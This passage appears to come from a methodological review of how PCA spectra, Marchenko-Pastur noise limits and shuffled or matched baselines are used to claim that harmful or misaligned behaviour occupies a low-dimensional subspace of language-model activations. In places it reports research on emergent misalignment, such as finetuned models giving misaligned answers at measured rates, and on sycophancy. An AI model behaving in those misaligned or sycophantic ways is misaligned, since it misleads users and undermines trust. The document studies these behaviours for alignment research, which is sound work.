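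The share also depends heavily on the layer. In the table, it differs greatly between layers 4 and 10 of the same model on the same articles. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% at layer 12 and 11% at the last layer.

If the first token causes the concentration, the effect should disappear when that token is left out. Delisle and Tan refitted the components without the first position, using passages of up to 128 tokens.

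| Model | All tokens | First position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token, the first position accounts for nearly all of the concentration, and leaving it out lowers the share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, leaving out the first position changes almost nothing, so large activations must also occur elsewhere in the text. The two Llama rows differ only in whether the software adds a BOS token, a default setting that many researchers never check. With the first position left out, the share is 3% with the BOS token and 91% without it.

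Filtering activations by norm is more reliable than filtering them by position. In Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan removed every activation whose norm was more than five times the median. This excluded 0.8% of the tokens and reduced the first component's share of variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of ten and twenty times the median gave the same result, so the massive tokens have much larger norms than the ordinary ones, with a wide gap between them.

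Image models can show the same effect. In DINOv2-base, the first component held 96% of the variance of the image-patch activations. In a version with four extra tokens, where the model can keep massive values, it held 4%. Gulati and Raval's vision tower is a different model, but massive values in a few patches could also explain its concentrated spectra.

### What a high percentage can leave out

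When one component holds nearly all the variance, a description of the data can score extremely well on explained variance and still miss most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another. Delisle and Tan showed this with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

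The two figures agree once the size of the remainder is clear. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of total} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained share of the remainder}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so the rest of the variance is 0.112%. A third of that is 0.037%, and 100% minus 0.037% is 99.96%.

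The full PCA spectrum also makes the variance outside the first component look much more concentrated than it is. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first 65 components together explain about 99.9% of the variance, but components 2 to 65 capture only 41% of the variance outside the first. Across nine models, this second share ranged from 26% to 66%. A threshold rank of 1 at the 95% or 99% level, meaning that the first component alone reaches that share, would not reveal this.

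The small share of variance outside the top components can hold basic information. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages an activation came from. At layers where two components held 98% of the variance, a classifier that used only those two did no better than chance, while one that used everything else was right 96–99% of the time. If the language of a text can be absent from the top components, a harmful behavior can be too. Only an intervention can show whether the top components affect the model's output.

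The relation above also gives a rough baseline for the model family that Gulati and Raval used. Delisle and Tan tested published autoencoders for Gemma-3-1B, a smaller relative of Gemma3-4B, on Wikipedia text without start tokens. At layers 7 and 13, the unexplained share of the variance outside the first component was a little over twice the unexplained share of the total variance. The first component must therefore hold at least 53% of the variance at layer 7 and 55% at layer 13. At layer 22 the minimum is 26%. If one component can hold half the variance on encyclopedia text, ten components holding 60–70% are not surprising in themselves. However, the Wikipedia figures cover all tokens, while Gulati and Raval describe using only the last token of each prompt.

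### Evidence that the residual stream is nearly full rank

Some measurements seem to contradict this. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank of ten million activations from each part of the model they studied. It was around 90% of the width for the residual stream, about as high for MLP outputs, and about 60% for attention outputs. Their main example was a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one layer away from where Delisle and Tan found a single component with 97% of the variance.

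Both results are correct. They differ partly because Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose norms lay more than five standard deviations from the mean, to keep outliers from inflating the variance along certain directions. This removed the tokens that Delisle and Tan were studying.

The other reason is that Wang and colleagues used Roy and Vetterli's original definition of effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values and so gives small directions far more weight than their share of the variance. For example, if one of 1,000 directions holds 97% of the variance and the other 999 share the remaining 3% equally, the large direction gets only about 15% of the weight under this definition.

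| Measure | With the dominant direction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 97% | 0.1% |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 999 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.4 | 999 |
| Effective rank from singular values | about 530 | 999 |

Even with the dominant direction included, the last measure comes to about 53% of the width, while the participation ratio stays close to 1.

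Wang and colleagues also found that every singular value of the residual stream was more than 1% of the largest one, while about 75% of the singular values for attention outputs passed that threshold. But a direction whose singular value is 1% of the largest has only a ten-thousandth of the top direction's variance, so a direction can pass the threshold and still contribute almost nothing to an explained-variance spectrum.

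Even without its outliers, the residual stream's variance is far from evenly spread. Delisle and Tan left out the first position in Llama-3.1-8B and measured a 2.9% share of the variance for a single direction, more than 100 times an equal share among the model's 4,096 directions. Activations on ordinary text have a few enormous outliers, and the rest of their variance is spread moderately unevenly over a very large number of directions.

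The lower figure for attention outputs comes largely from the matrix that combines the attention heads and writes their result into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that this matrix shrinks some directions, which compresses the heads' output further. They call attention outputs low-dimensional, but 60% of 4,096 is almost 2,500 directions, while Gulati and Raval used the same word for ten. Because the figures for attention outputs and the residual stream differ so much (60% and 90%), a spectrum from attention outputs, where Shah and colleagues trained their probes, needs to be compared with other attention outputs and not with the residual stream.

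### The last token of a prompt

Studies of behavior often keep only the last token's activation from each prompt. This leaves out the first token, which causes nearly all the concentration in Llama-3.1-8B. Delisle and Tan did not measure last tokens separately or use chat-formatted text, so their 97% is not the figure to expect from such a study.

Chat models place each message inside a template of fixed tokens, so the prompt usually ends with the same token every time, such as a marker that opens the model's turn. Unlike a spectrum over all tokens, which covers thousands of different tokens, a spectrum over last tokens may cover only one. In that case, the activations differ only because attention has brought in information from different prompts. They probably share a large component, which would dominate an uncentered decomposition and disappear from a centered one. How concentrated the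 remaining variance is depends on how the prompts differ, and a spectrum over all tokens is not enough to predict it.

Template tokens can also have massive activations, since these tend to occur at special tokens and delimiters. If the last token has a massive activation in every prompt, centering removes the effect. The effect is worst when this is true of only some prompts, which could happen if a few end differently from the others. If three of 150 prompts have a value of 100 along some direction and the rest have a total variance of 1, that direction would hold 99.5% of the variance after centering. The researcher could find the three outliers by listing the 150 norms, then compute the spectrum with and without them.

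Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt carries a different risk. Suppose the first token's activation has a norm of 1,000 in a fixed direction. It contributes 50 to the average for a 20-token prompt but only 25 for a 40-token prompt. The top component would then mainly reflect prompt length, and if the harmful prompts were shorter, it would separate them from the harmless ones. This effect cannot have dominated the *PluriHarms* result for Qwen3-4B, which also averaged over tokens, because 42 components explained only 64% of the variance.

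## What the Marchenko-Pastur law rules out

A study that keeps one activation per prompt may have only a few hundred rows in a space of several thousand dimensions. With so few rows, the spectrum slopes even if the data have no structure. The Marchenko-Pastur law (1967) describes this slope for pure noise, which makes it the simplest null model for an explained-variance figure.

### Why noise has a sloping spectrum

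Suppose that each of *N* activations consists of *d* independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $s^2$. No direction is special. With unlimited data the variance would be $s^2$ in every direction, so every true eigenvalue equals $s^2$. Now let *N* and *d* grow large together with a fixed ratio $c = d/N$. As Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, set out, the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread over the interval from $s^2(1-\sqrt{c})^2$ to $s^2(1+\sqrt{c})^2$, with density

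$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi s^2 c\,\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ are the two ends. This range of noise eigenvalues is called the bulk. If there are fewer activations than dimensions, so that $c > 1$, a fraction $1 - 1/c$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the bulk, so noise produces no stray outliers.

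The eigenvalues spread out because PCA picks the direction with the most variance in the sample, and with thousands of dimensions and few points, some direction always has high variance by chance. In the extreme case of two points, the centered data lie on a line, so one component explains all the variance. With more data, the chance alignments shrink and the eigenvalues converge to their common true value.

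The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 samples of noise in 500 dimensions. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts sample eigenvalues spread from about 0.09 to 2.9. The textbook points out that someone who saw only this spectrum might believe the data had low-dimensional structure.

### Noise benchmarks by sample size

The law gives a limit for any explained-variance figure. Each of the top *k* eigenvalues is at most about $s^2(1+\sqrt{c})^2$, and the total variance is about $d s^2$, so the top *k* components of pure noise hold at most about

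$$k\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^2$$

of the variance. The noise level cancels out. For activations of length 2,560, as in Gemma3-4B, the limits are as follows.

| Activations (*N*) | *c* | Upper edge, with $s^2 = 1$ | Limit for the first component | Limit for the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 128 | 151.6 | 5.9% | 59% |
| 150 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 10.24 | 17.6 | 0.7% | 7% |
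| 2,560 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 1.35 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

With 20 activations, the top ten components are half of those with nonzero variance, so they can't all lie at the upper edge of the bulk. Averaging over the upper half of the bulk gives about 54% of the variance explained by the top ten.

Gulati and Raval's 60–70% is therefore far too high for pure noise, whether they had 150, 250 or 2,560 rows. Noise would reach 60% only with fewer than about 18 rows, so the uncertainty about their sample size does not matter for this null model. In a study with 20 prompts, however, noise alone could produce 54%.

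Other published figures also easily exceed the limit for noise. Lu and colleagues needed 19 components to reach 70% of the variance of 377 role vectors from Llama 3.3 70B. Even if those vectors had only 1,000 coordinates, noise would put at most 13% of the variance into 19 components. Shah and colleagues found at least 95% of the variance of 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B in one component. Those probes have 4,096 coordinates, so noise would put at most 2.3% into one component.

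There is a similar benchmark for the participation ratio. The eigenvalues of the bulk have mean $s^2$ and variance $c s^4$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{d}.$$

Noise that fills all 2,560 dimensions equally has a participation ratio of about 228 when measured from 250 activations, and about 19.8 when measured from 20. A finding of "about 20 effective dimensions" from 20 prompts therefore reflects the number of prompts.

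### When a real direction stands out

Real data may contain a few strong directions as well as noise. In 2001 Iain Johnstone proposed the spiked covariance model, in which all true eigenvalues equal $s^2$ except for a few larger ones, called spikes. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) credits Baik, Ben Arous and Péché with discovering in 2005 that a spike affects the largest sample eigenvalue only if it exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the top of the spectrum looks the same as it would for noise alone.

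*Mathematics of Data Science* derives the threshold for a single spike. Set $s^2 = 1$ and add a signal of variance $\beta$ along one direction, so that the true eigenvalue there is $L = 1 + \beta$. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the sample eigenvalues of the noise alone. A sample eigenvalue $\lambda$ beyond the noise must then satisfy, for large *d*,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda - \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

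The left side gets smaller as $\lambda$ moves away from the bulk, so it is largest right at the upper edge, where the Marchenko-Pastur law gives it the value $1/\sqrt{c}$. If $1/\beta$ is greater than that, no value of $\lambda$ outside the bulk solves the equation. The spike separates only if $\beta > \sqrt{c}$, which means

$$L > 1 + \sqrt{c}.$$

Above the threshold, as Baik and Silverstein proved, the outlier appears near

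$$L + \frac{cL}{L-1}.$$

The formula holds well at realistic sizes. In a simulation by Baik and Silverstein with 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, the formula gives outliers at 6 and 6.67 for true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The simulated outliers were at 5.85 and 6.40 with Gaussian data, and at 6.01 and 6.73 when every entry was −1 or 1.

An outlier is larger than the true eigenvalue behind it, and its direction is also wrong to some degree. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the limit that Johnstone and Lu found for the match between the top component and the true direction. In the notation used here, the squared cosine of the angle between them is

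$$\frac{(L-1)^2 - c}{(L-1)^2 + c(L-1)}.$$

(*Mathematics of Data Science* prints $c$ instead of $c(L-1)$ in the denominator, which gives values that are too high.) Suppose one direction has ten times the variance of the noise.

| Activations (*N*) | Threshold for *L* | Upper edge | Outlier for *L* = 10 | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.3 | 151.6 | none | 0 |
| 150 | 5.1 | 26.3 | 29.0 | 0.27 |
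| 250 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 0.41 |
| 2,560 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 10.0 | 0.997 |

With 250 activations, the outlier at 21.4 is clearly beyond the noise, so the component is real. But it lies about 50 degrees from the true direction, so deleting it from the activations would leave 59% of the signal's squared length. If the deletion fails to remove a behavior, the reason could therefore be that the component was badly located. A researcher would need roughly 2,900 activations to raise the squared cosine between the component and the true direction to 0.9.

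The threshold also applies to the earlier example, in which a 4-unit shift between harmful and harmless responses raised the variance along one direction from 1 to 5. If this direction lies among 2,560 dimensions of unit noise, the threshold with 250 responses is 4.2. The outlier eigenvalue should appear at 17.8, but the noise edge is at 17.6, so sampling noise could obscure it. Its eigenvector has a squared cosine of only 0.10 with the harmful direction. With 150 responses, the outlier does not separate from the noise at all. Yet a cut-off along the harmful direction would still sort nearly all the responses correctly. Using the labels gives a better estimate of that direction. Subtracting the average harmless response from the average harmful one gives a squared cosine of about 0.28 on the same 250 responses.

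Below the threshold, the top component contains essentially no information about the spike. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) describes Debashis Paul's proof that, when samples outnumber dimensions, the top component becomes perpendicular to the true direction. More data can fix this, because every spike eventually passes the threshold as *c* falls toward zero (*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, 2026).

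The threshold $1+\sqrt{c}$ applies to true eigenvalues, which nobody observes, while the upper edge $(1+\sqrt{c})^2$ applies to sample eigenvalues. The two are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), a thesis on language and vision models, treats the two conditions as equivalent. With 250 activations, the threshold is 4.2 and the edge is 17.6, so someone who compared a true eigenvalue of 10 with the edge would wrongly conclude that it was undetectable.

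### Why harmless activations fail the test too

The null model assumes that the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, that the rows are independent, and that extreme values are rare. If a spectrum departs from the law, at least one of these assumptions is false. When Gaussian data has a separated eigenvalue, Baik and Silverstein conclude only that the samples are not independent and identically distributed noise. Activations on harmless text violate all of these assumptions.

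Even an untrained network's activations exceed the Marchenko-Pastur limit for noise. In Delisle and Tan's untrained copies of Pythia-160M, the first component held about 4–5% of the variance on Wikipedia text. For noise with the same 768 coordinates, that share would stay below about 1.6% with a single 128-token passage, and lower still with more text.

Differences in topic alone can create outliers. Alpay and Kilictas (2026) proved in *Latent Object Permanence* that if activations form *k* clusters with equal noise in every direction around each center, at most *k* − 1 true eigenvalues exceed the noise level. Prompts on eleven well-separated topics could therefore produce ten outliers without any harmful behavior. They also report that the spectra of real models' residual streams often have a bulk with spikes, which they take as a sign of stable internal "objects" used in reasoning, but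 their theorem applies equally well to clusters formed by topic or prompt format.

A single long activation can produce an outlier eigenvalue that looks like a real direction. If one of 250 rows of noise with 2,560 coordinates is 50% longer than the rest, Baik and Silverstein's formula, with the roles of rows and columns exchanged, gives an outlier near 24.8. A real direction with ten times the noise variance gives only 21.4. Massive activations violate the Marchenko-Pastur law's assumption of identically distributed entries far more severely.

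Dependence between tokens makes the benchmark too low. If 2,560 activations came from 20 texts, and all 128 activations from each text were identical, the spectrum would be the same as that of 20 activations. The top ten components of noise would then hold 54% of the variance, but a researcher who entered *N* = 2,560 would compare this with 1.6%. In practice, activations from one text are not identical, so the right benchmark lies between these two figures. The same problem arises when a study counts several answers to one prompt as separate samples.

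Some researchers nevertheless treat outliers as meaningful in themselves. In *RMT-KD*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) used the law to shrink networks. They trained a model with the BERT-base architecture on SST, a sentiment classification dataset, and compared its activation spectra with the noise edge. A few eigenvalues exceeded the edge in the embedding layer, and a larger fraction did in deeper layers. They called the outlying directions "causal", projected activations onto them and retrained the smaller network, which kept its accuracy to within two or three percentage points with about 80% fewer parameters. This is good evidence that a retrained network can keep most of its accuracy using only those directions. It does not show what any one of them does, and the outliers appeared on ordinary sentiment data, so they can occur without harmful behavior.

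*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) uses distance from the law as a measurement instead. Its method, EigenTrack, takes the activations of about the last 30 tokens as a model writes, computes features of their spectrum and gives them to a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). For the largest Llama model tested, the classifier gave a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen factual answer 89% of the time. This can work even though the null model is false, because the classifier learns from labeled examples of both hallucinations and factual answers. The factual answers had more concentrated spectra, while the spectra of hallucinations were closer to noise, so concentration can't by itself be a sign of undesirable behavior.

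### Choosing how many components to trust

Under the spiked model, a simple rule is to keep only the components whose eigenvalues lie above the noise edge. This has a clearer justification than looking for a bend in the variance curve, which is how Gulati and Raval chose ten components. *Mathematics of Data Science* calls the rule "often too simplistic", because real samples are finite and real noise may be non-Gaussian or stronger in some directions than others. The rule is most useful for ruling out components below the edge, whose directions deserve little trust, since a component above the edge still needs an explanation.

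On simple data, the choice of rule may make no difference. *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) analyzes fossil-tooth measurements, the kind of data that Jolliffe and Cadima used. The dataset has about one variable for every ten samples. A threshold based on the Marchenko-Pastur law selected two components, as did the bend in the curve.

The rule requires the noise variance $s^2$, which is unknown for activations. Ettori and colleagues start from the median eigenvalue and adjust the estimate until the curve fits the histogram. The median can mislead in different ways depending on the sample size, even though a few spikes hardly move it.

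With 2,560 activations of length 2,560, the median eigenvalue of noise is only about 0.65$s^2$. A researcher who used this median as an estimate of $s^2$ would place the upper edge at 2.6$s^2$ instead of 4$s^2$, and would then count about 10% of the eigenvalues of pure noise, or about 250, as signal.

With 250 activations, about 90% of the eigenvalues are zero, so the median is also zero and every component with any variance counts as signal. Leaving out the zeros raises the median to about 10$s^2$, which makes the edge ten times too high.

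A very large sample also causes trouble, because with 100,000 activations the edge is only 1.35 times the noise variance, just above the median eigenvalue. Half of all eigenvalues are above the median by definition, so any spectrum that declines at a moderate rate will have hundreds of "significant" components.

Gavish and Donoho corrected the bias for pure noise in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) by dividing the median by its expected value under the Marchenko-Pastur law. Their correction solves the problem at 2,560 activations. It cannot help if the variance of the supposed noise differs between directions, because then there is no single $s^2$ to estimate. In *RMT-KD*, the quantile used for the starting estimate changes how many directions survive, and Ettori and colleagues adjust it to control how much they compress. This is reasonable for compression,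 because accuracy can be tested afterwards. A paper that reports the dimension of a behavior has no such test, so it would need to show that its count does not depend on the quantile.

Researchers can also check the shape of the whole bulk. For 250 activations of length 2,560, the law puts all nonzero eigenvalues between 4.8 and 17.6 times $s^2$, so the largest is less than four times the smallest. If the eigenvalues outside the top few span a much wider range, the data do not fit this noise model, and the edge has no clear meaning. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) found a similar mismatch in matrices that describe the curvature of a network's training loss. The law predicted a gap above zero, but most of the eigenvalues clustered near zero. Granziol argued that the matrices were too large for finite size to explain the difference. Permuting the data gives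 a null model that does not assume equal variances.

### Weight matrices are a different case

Much of the work that applies the law to neural networks, such as Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), concerns weights instead of activations. The law has a firmer basis for weights, because developers usually fill a weight matrix with independent random numbers before training. The matrix's spectrum therefore follows the law at first, and a later departure is a sign that training changed the matrix. Activations have no such starting point, as the untrained copies of Pythia-160M show.

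Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (*Small Singular Values Matter*, 2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law. The query matrices, which help attention heads choose what to attend to, had many outliers, while the attention-output matrices stayed close to random. The researchers then ran the models on Wikipedia text or books and computed the principal components of the activations entering each matrix. The outlying directions of the weights overlapped strongly with these components, unlike the directions inside the bulk. Training therefore seems to shape weights around the directions in which ordinary text varies, so an outlier in a weight matrix is no more specific to a behavior than one in an activation spectrum.

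Some of the overlap occurred at unusually small singular values. Staats and colleagues found that removing the small singular values had little effect before finetuning on a task but substantially degraded performance afterwards. They concluded that finetuning mainly refines these parts of the spectrum. If this also holds for finetuning on harmful data, a search limited to the largest singular values of the weights could miss much of what changed.

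The fit can also vary between layers of one model. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) shows two layers of the same vision transformer, one with 99.7% of its spectrum in the bulk and a fitting error of 0.01, the other with 73% in the bulk and an error of 0.74.

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers in the attention weights of 11 models. They estimate the noise variance of a square matrix as half the median squared singular value, which they acknowledge is approximate. With the standard formula for the Marchenko-Pastur edge, this estimate would mark about 31% of the singular values of a square pure-noise matrix as signal. They report 33–39% for the square matrices in their models, so the count alone is weak evidence of learned structure.

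Their interventions are more informative. Setting all the outliers to zero in Mistral-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 81% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. Removing values below the threshold usually did much less damage, though Dewage and colleagues mostly tested this on other models and matched the number of values removed, not their size. One exception was in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, which hold the content that attention heads pass on. Zeroing 7,013 singular values below the threshold there lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66% to 25%, no better than guessing.

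## Baselines that share the model, the prompts and the sample size

Harmless activations also exceed the noise limit, so a large component alone is not evidence about harmful behavior. A better comparison is a matched baseline, which repeats the calculation on data that share the model, layer, token position, sample size and prompts but lack the behavior. In practice no dataset meets all these conditions, so researchers have to choose which to hold fixed. A model that misbehaves has different weights from one that does not, and a harmful answer uses different words from a harmless one.

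### Control data

The easiest control is to run the finetuned model's prompts and answers through the original model and record activations at the same layer and token positions. If ten components explain 65% of the variance in the finetuned model and 64% in the original, finetuning did not cause the concentration.

If the two spectra differ, the cause may be finetuning in general, as in BLOOM-560M, rather than the harmful content. To rule this out, a researcher can finetune a second copy of the model on harmless data, with the same number and length of examples, the same adapter rank and the same number of training steps. For Gulati and Raval's model, the control data could be the same photographs and questions with neutral answers.

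The best-known control of this kind comes from the original work on emergent misalignment by Betley and co-workers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes how they kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, which changed the implied intent but almost none of the tokens. Researchers still need to check that such a control lacks the misaligned behavior. In the same paper's tests on a 14-billion-parameter model finetuned on each dataset, the control was misaligned too. The "educational" versions gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, and the insecure-code versions 1.8–5.2%.

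Another option is to compare one finetuned model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones, which rules out differences in weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. It averages a model's activations over each answer and takes the mean difference, but cautions that the resulting direction may also encode content or style. A difference between the spectra of the two sets of answers could also reflect content or style.

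The two groups of answers also need to be the same size and have the same mix of questions. Suppose 80 of 400 answers are misaligned. In 2,560 dimensions, the top ten components of pure noise hold up to 17% of the variance with 80 rows but 6% with 320, so the misaligned answers would look more concentrated simply because there are fewer of them. If 60 of the 80 came from two questions, that alone would also narrow their spectrum. Drawing as many aligned answers as misaligned ones from each question fixes both problems.

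For claims about harmful requests, the control is a set of harmless prompts matched in topic, length and template. For example, a question about how to break into a car could be paired with one of similar length about how car locks work. Matching rules out topic, the effect of prompt length on averaged activations, and differences in the final token as explanations, but some difference in wording always remains. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compared activations for one mathematics problem in eleven languages. Translation kept the problem fixed but changed the wording and tokenization, so they called the result "language-associated variation" rather than an effect of language itself.

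### Shuffling each coordinate

Researchers without control data can build a null model from the activations themselves. The standard method is parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), Horn simulated independent data with the same variances as the real data and used the average simulated eigenvalues as cut-offs. In 1992 Buja and Eyuboglu replaced the simulation with shuffling, which gives the procedure that *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes as widely used:

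1. Center the activation matrix.
2. Shuffle the values of each coordinate across the rows, independently of the other coordinates.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
4. Repeat many times, and find the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second-largest, and so on.
5. Starting from the largest, keep each real component whose eigenvalue exceeds its percentile, and stop at the first that does not.

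Unlike the Marchenko-Pastur law, this null model allows coordinates to have unequal variances. Shuffling removes only the relations between coordinates, so a coordinate with outsized variance keeps that variance and cannot produce a "significant" component on its own.

Harmless text has many such relations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied parallel analysis to passages of up to 192 tokens from three question-answering datasets. Across five small language models, the median number of significant components was 39. Finding ten significant components in a harmful dataset is therefore not unusual.

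Karasan also found that the count depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In many transformers, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the neighboring weights to compensate leaves the model's outputs and the spectrum of the centered activations unchanged. But rotation changes the variance of each coordinate, and the shuffled reference depends on those variances. With centered data, rotating the coordinates changed the component count in 1,141 of 1,200 passages. In the full procedure, which also standardizes each coordinate, the median change was two components, so the method still gives a rough count, but the difference between 37 and 39 components matters little.

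Column shuffling can also select far too many components when some rows are noisier than others. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) reports a simulation with one real component and noise that varied between blocks of the matrix. Column shuffling selected eleven components. The paper's alternative, which randomly flips the sign of each entry but keeps its size and position, selected one. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, a researcher who makes 19 flipped copies and keeps only components whose singular values exceed the largest in every copy will get a false detection from pure noise at most 5% of the time.

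Sign-flipping has an advantage over column shuffling for transformer activations because it preserves each token's norm. If the data contain a massive token, the theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore guarantees a dominant singular value in the flipped copies too. Column shuffling would scatter that token's large values over different rows. However, if several massive tokens point in the same direction, random signs can break their alignment, so their component may still look significant.

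Strong components can also make parallel analysis miss weak ones, a problem that *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls shadowing. Suppose one direction draws equally on all coordinates and holds 90% of the variance. Shuffling turns that variance into noise, so the reference has ten times as much noise as the real data would have with that direction removed. A behavior with a small share of the variance could then fall below the cut-off. Removing the strong component and repeating the analysis reduces the problem.

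### Shuffling behavior labels

Another null model keeps the activations unchanged and shuffles the labels that mark answers as harmful or harmless. The researcher computes a statistic that uses the labels, such as the difference between the two groups' top-ten shares, then recomputes it after each of many shuffles. If shuffled labels often give a difference as large as the real one, the real difference could be due to chance.

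The spectrum of all the answers together does not depend on the labels, so shuffling them cannot test it. Shuffling also does not control for confounders. If harmful answers are longer, shuffling removes the correlation between label and length, so a difference caused by length will look significant.

If every question has both harmful and harmless answers, the researcher can shuffle labels within each question. If the label applies to the whole question, all answers to that question must receive the same label in each shuffle. In that case, four harmful and four harmless questions allow only 70 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%, regardless of how many answers the model gives.

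Any step that used the labels must also be repeated with shuffled labels. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) in 23 models. In each model, a classifier picked the 42 to 101 MLP coordinates most useful for recognizing sycophantic answers, and a median of 8 principal components explained 90% of the variance in those coordinates. But coordinates that predict the same label tend to correlate, which concentrates their variance in fewer components, and the selection also limits the spectrum to at most 101 dimensions. Their robustness protocol therefore calls for repeating both the selection and the PCA with shuffled labels. It also includes random coordinates from the same layers and a test of whether the components for one behavior predict another.

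### Gaussian data with the measured covariance

A stricter null model draws artificial activations from a Gaussian distribution with the mean $\bar{x}$ and covariance matrix $S$ of the real ones:

$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + S^{1/2}g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The eigenvalues of $S$ are the raw spectrum, so the artificial data have the same spectrum by construction. No raw spectrum can ever differ from this baseline, however unusual it is. The same is true of a null model that only changes the order of the data: *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) notes that its reordered texts have exactly the same covariance matrix and principal components as the originals.

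Drawing *N* new rows from a distribution with covariance $S$ adds sampling noise, which makes their spectrum steeper than that of $S$. For example, 250 rows of noise in 2,560 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 228, but 250 new rows drawn using their sample covariance have one of about 119. Without a correction, a researcher might conclude that the real activations are unusually high-dimensional. Rescaling the draws so that their sample covariance exactly equals $S$ removes the discrepancy.

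This null model is useful for statistics that the covariance does not fix. Neuroscientists use it in this way. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* tests whether rotating patterns in brain recordings are stronger than in artificial data with the same means and correlations. For language models, a suitable statistic is the share of a harm direction that lies within the top components. If $v$ is a random vector with covariance $S$ and mean zero, and the columns of $U_k$ are the top *k* components, then

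$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|U_k^\top v\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|v\|^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i.$$

If ten components hold 65% of the variance, the difference between two randomly chosen activations will have about 65% of its squared length in those components. A harm direction with the same share is therefore unremarkable, although it would look striking next to a direction chosen uniformly at random in 2,560 dimensions, which would have about 0.4%.

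Punglia and colleagues measured how much of the difference between translations lay in ten-dimensional "language subspaces", and included a control made of the top ten components computed without language labels. On new problems, at the middle layer where the language subspaces did worst, the subspace built from average activations captured 24.0% of the difference in one model and 32.8% in another, less than the control's 26.5% and 34.6%. A random ten-dimensional subspace captures only about 0.3%. A subspace built from differences within each problem captured more than the control in all four models, so the labels added some information.

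### Many answers to a few questions

Test sets for emergent misalignment often contain many answers to a few questions. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* samples 50 answers to each of eight standard questions. Its statistical tests use the question as the unit of analysis because answers to the same question are correlated.

This design can create a low-dimensional spectrum. The averages for *K* questions span at most *K* − 1 directions after centering, so the averages for eight questions span at most seven. Let $B$ be the variance between the question averages and $W$ the variance of answers around them. The top seven components capture at least as much variance as the seven directions of the averages, so their share is at least

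$$\frac{B}{B+W}.$$

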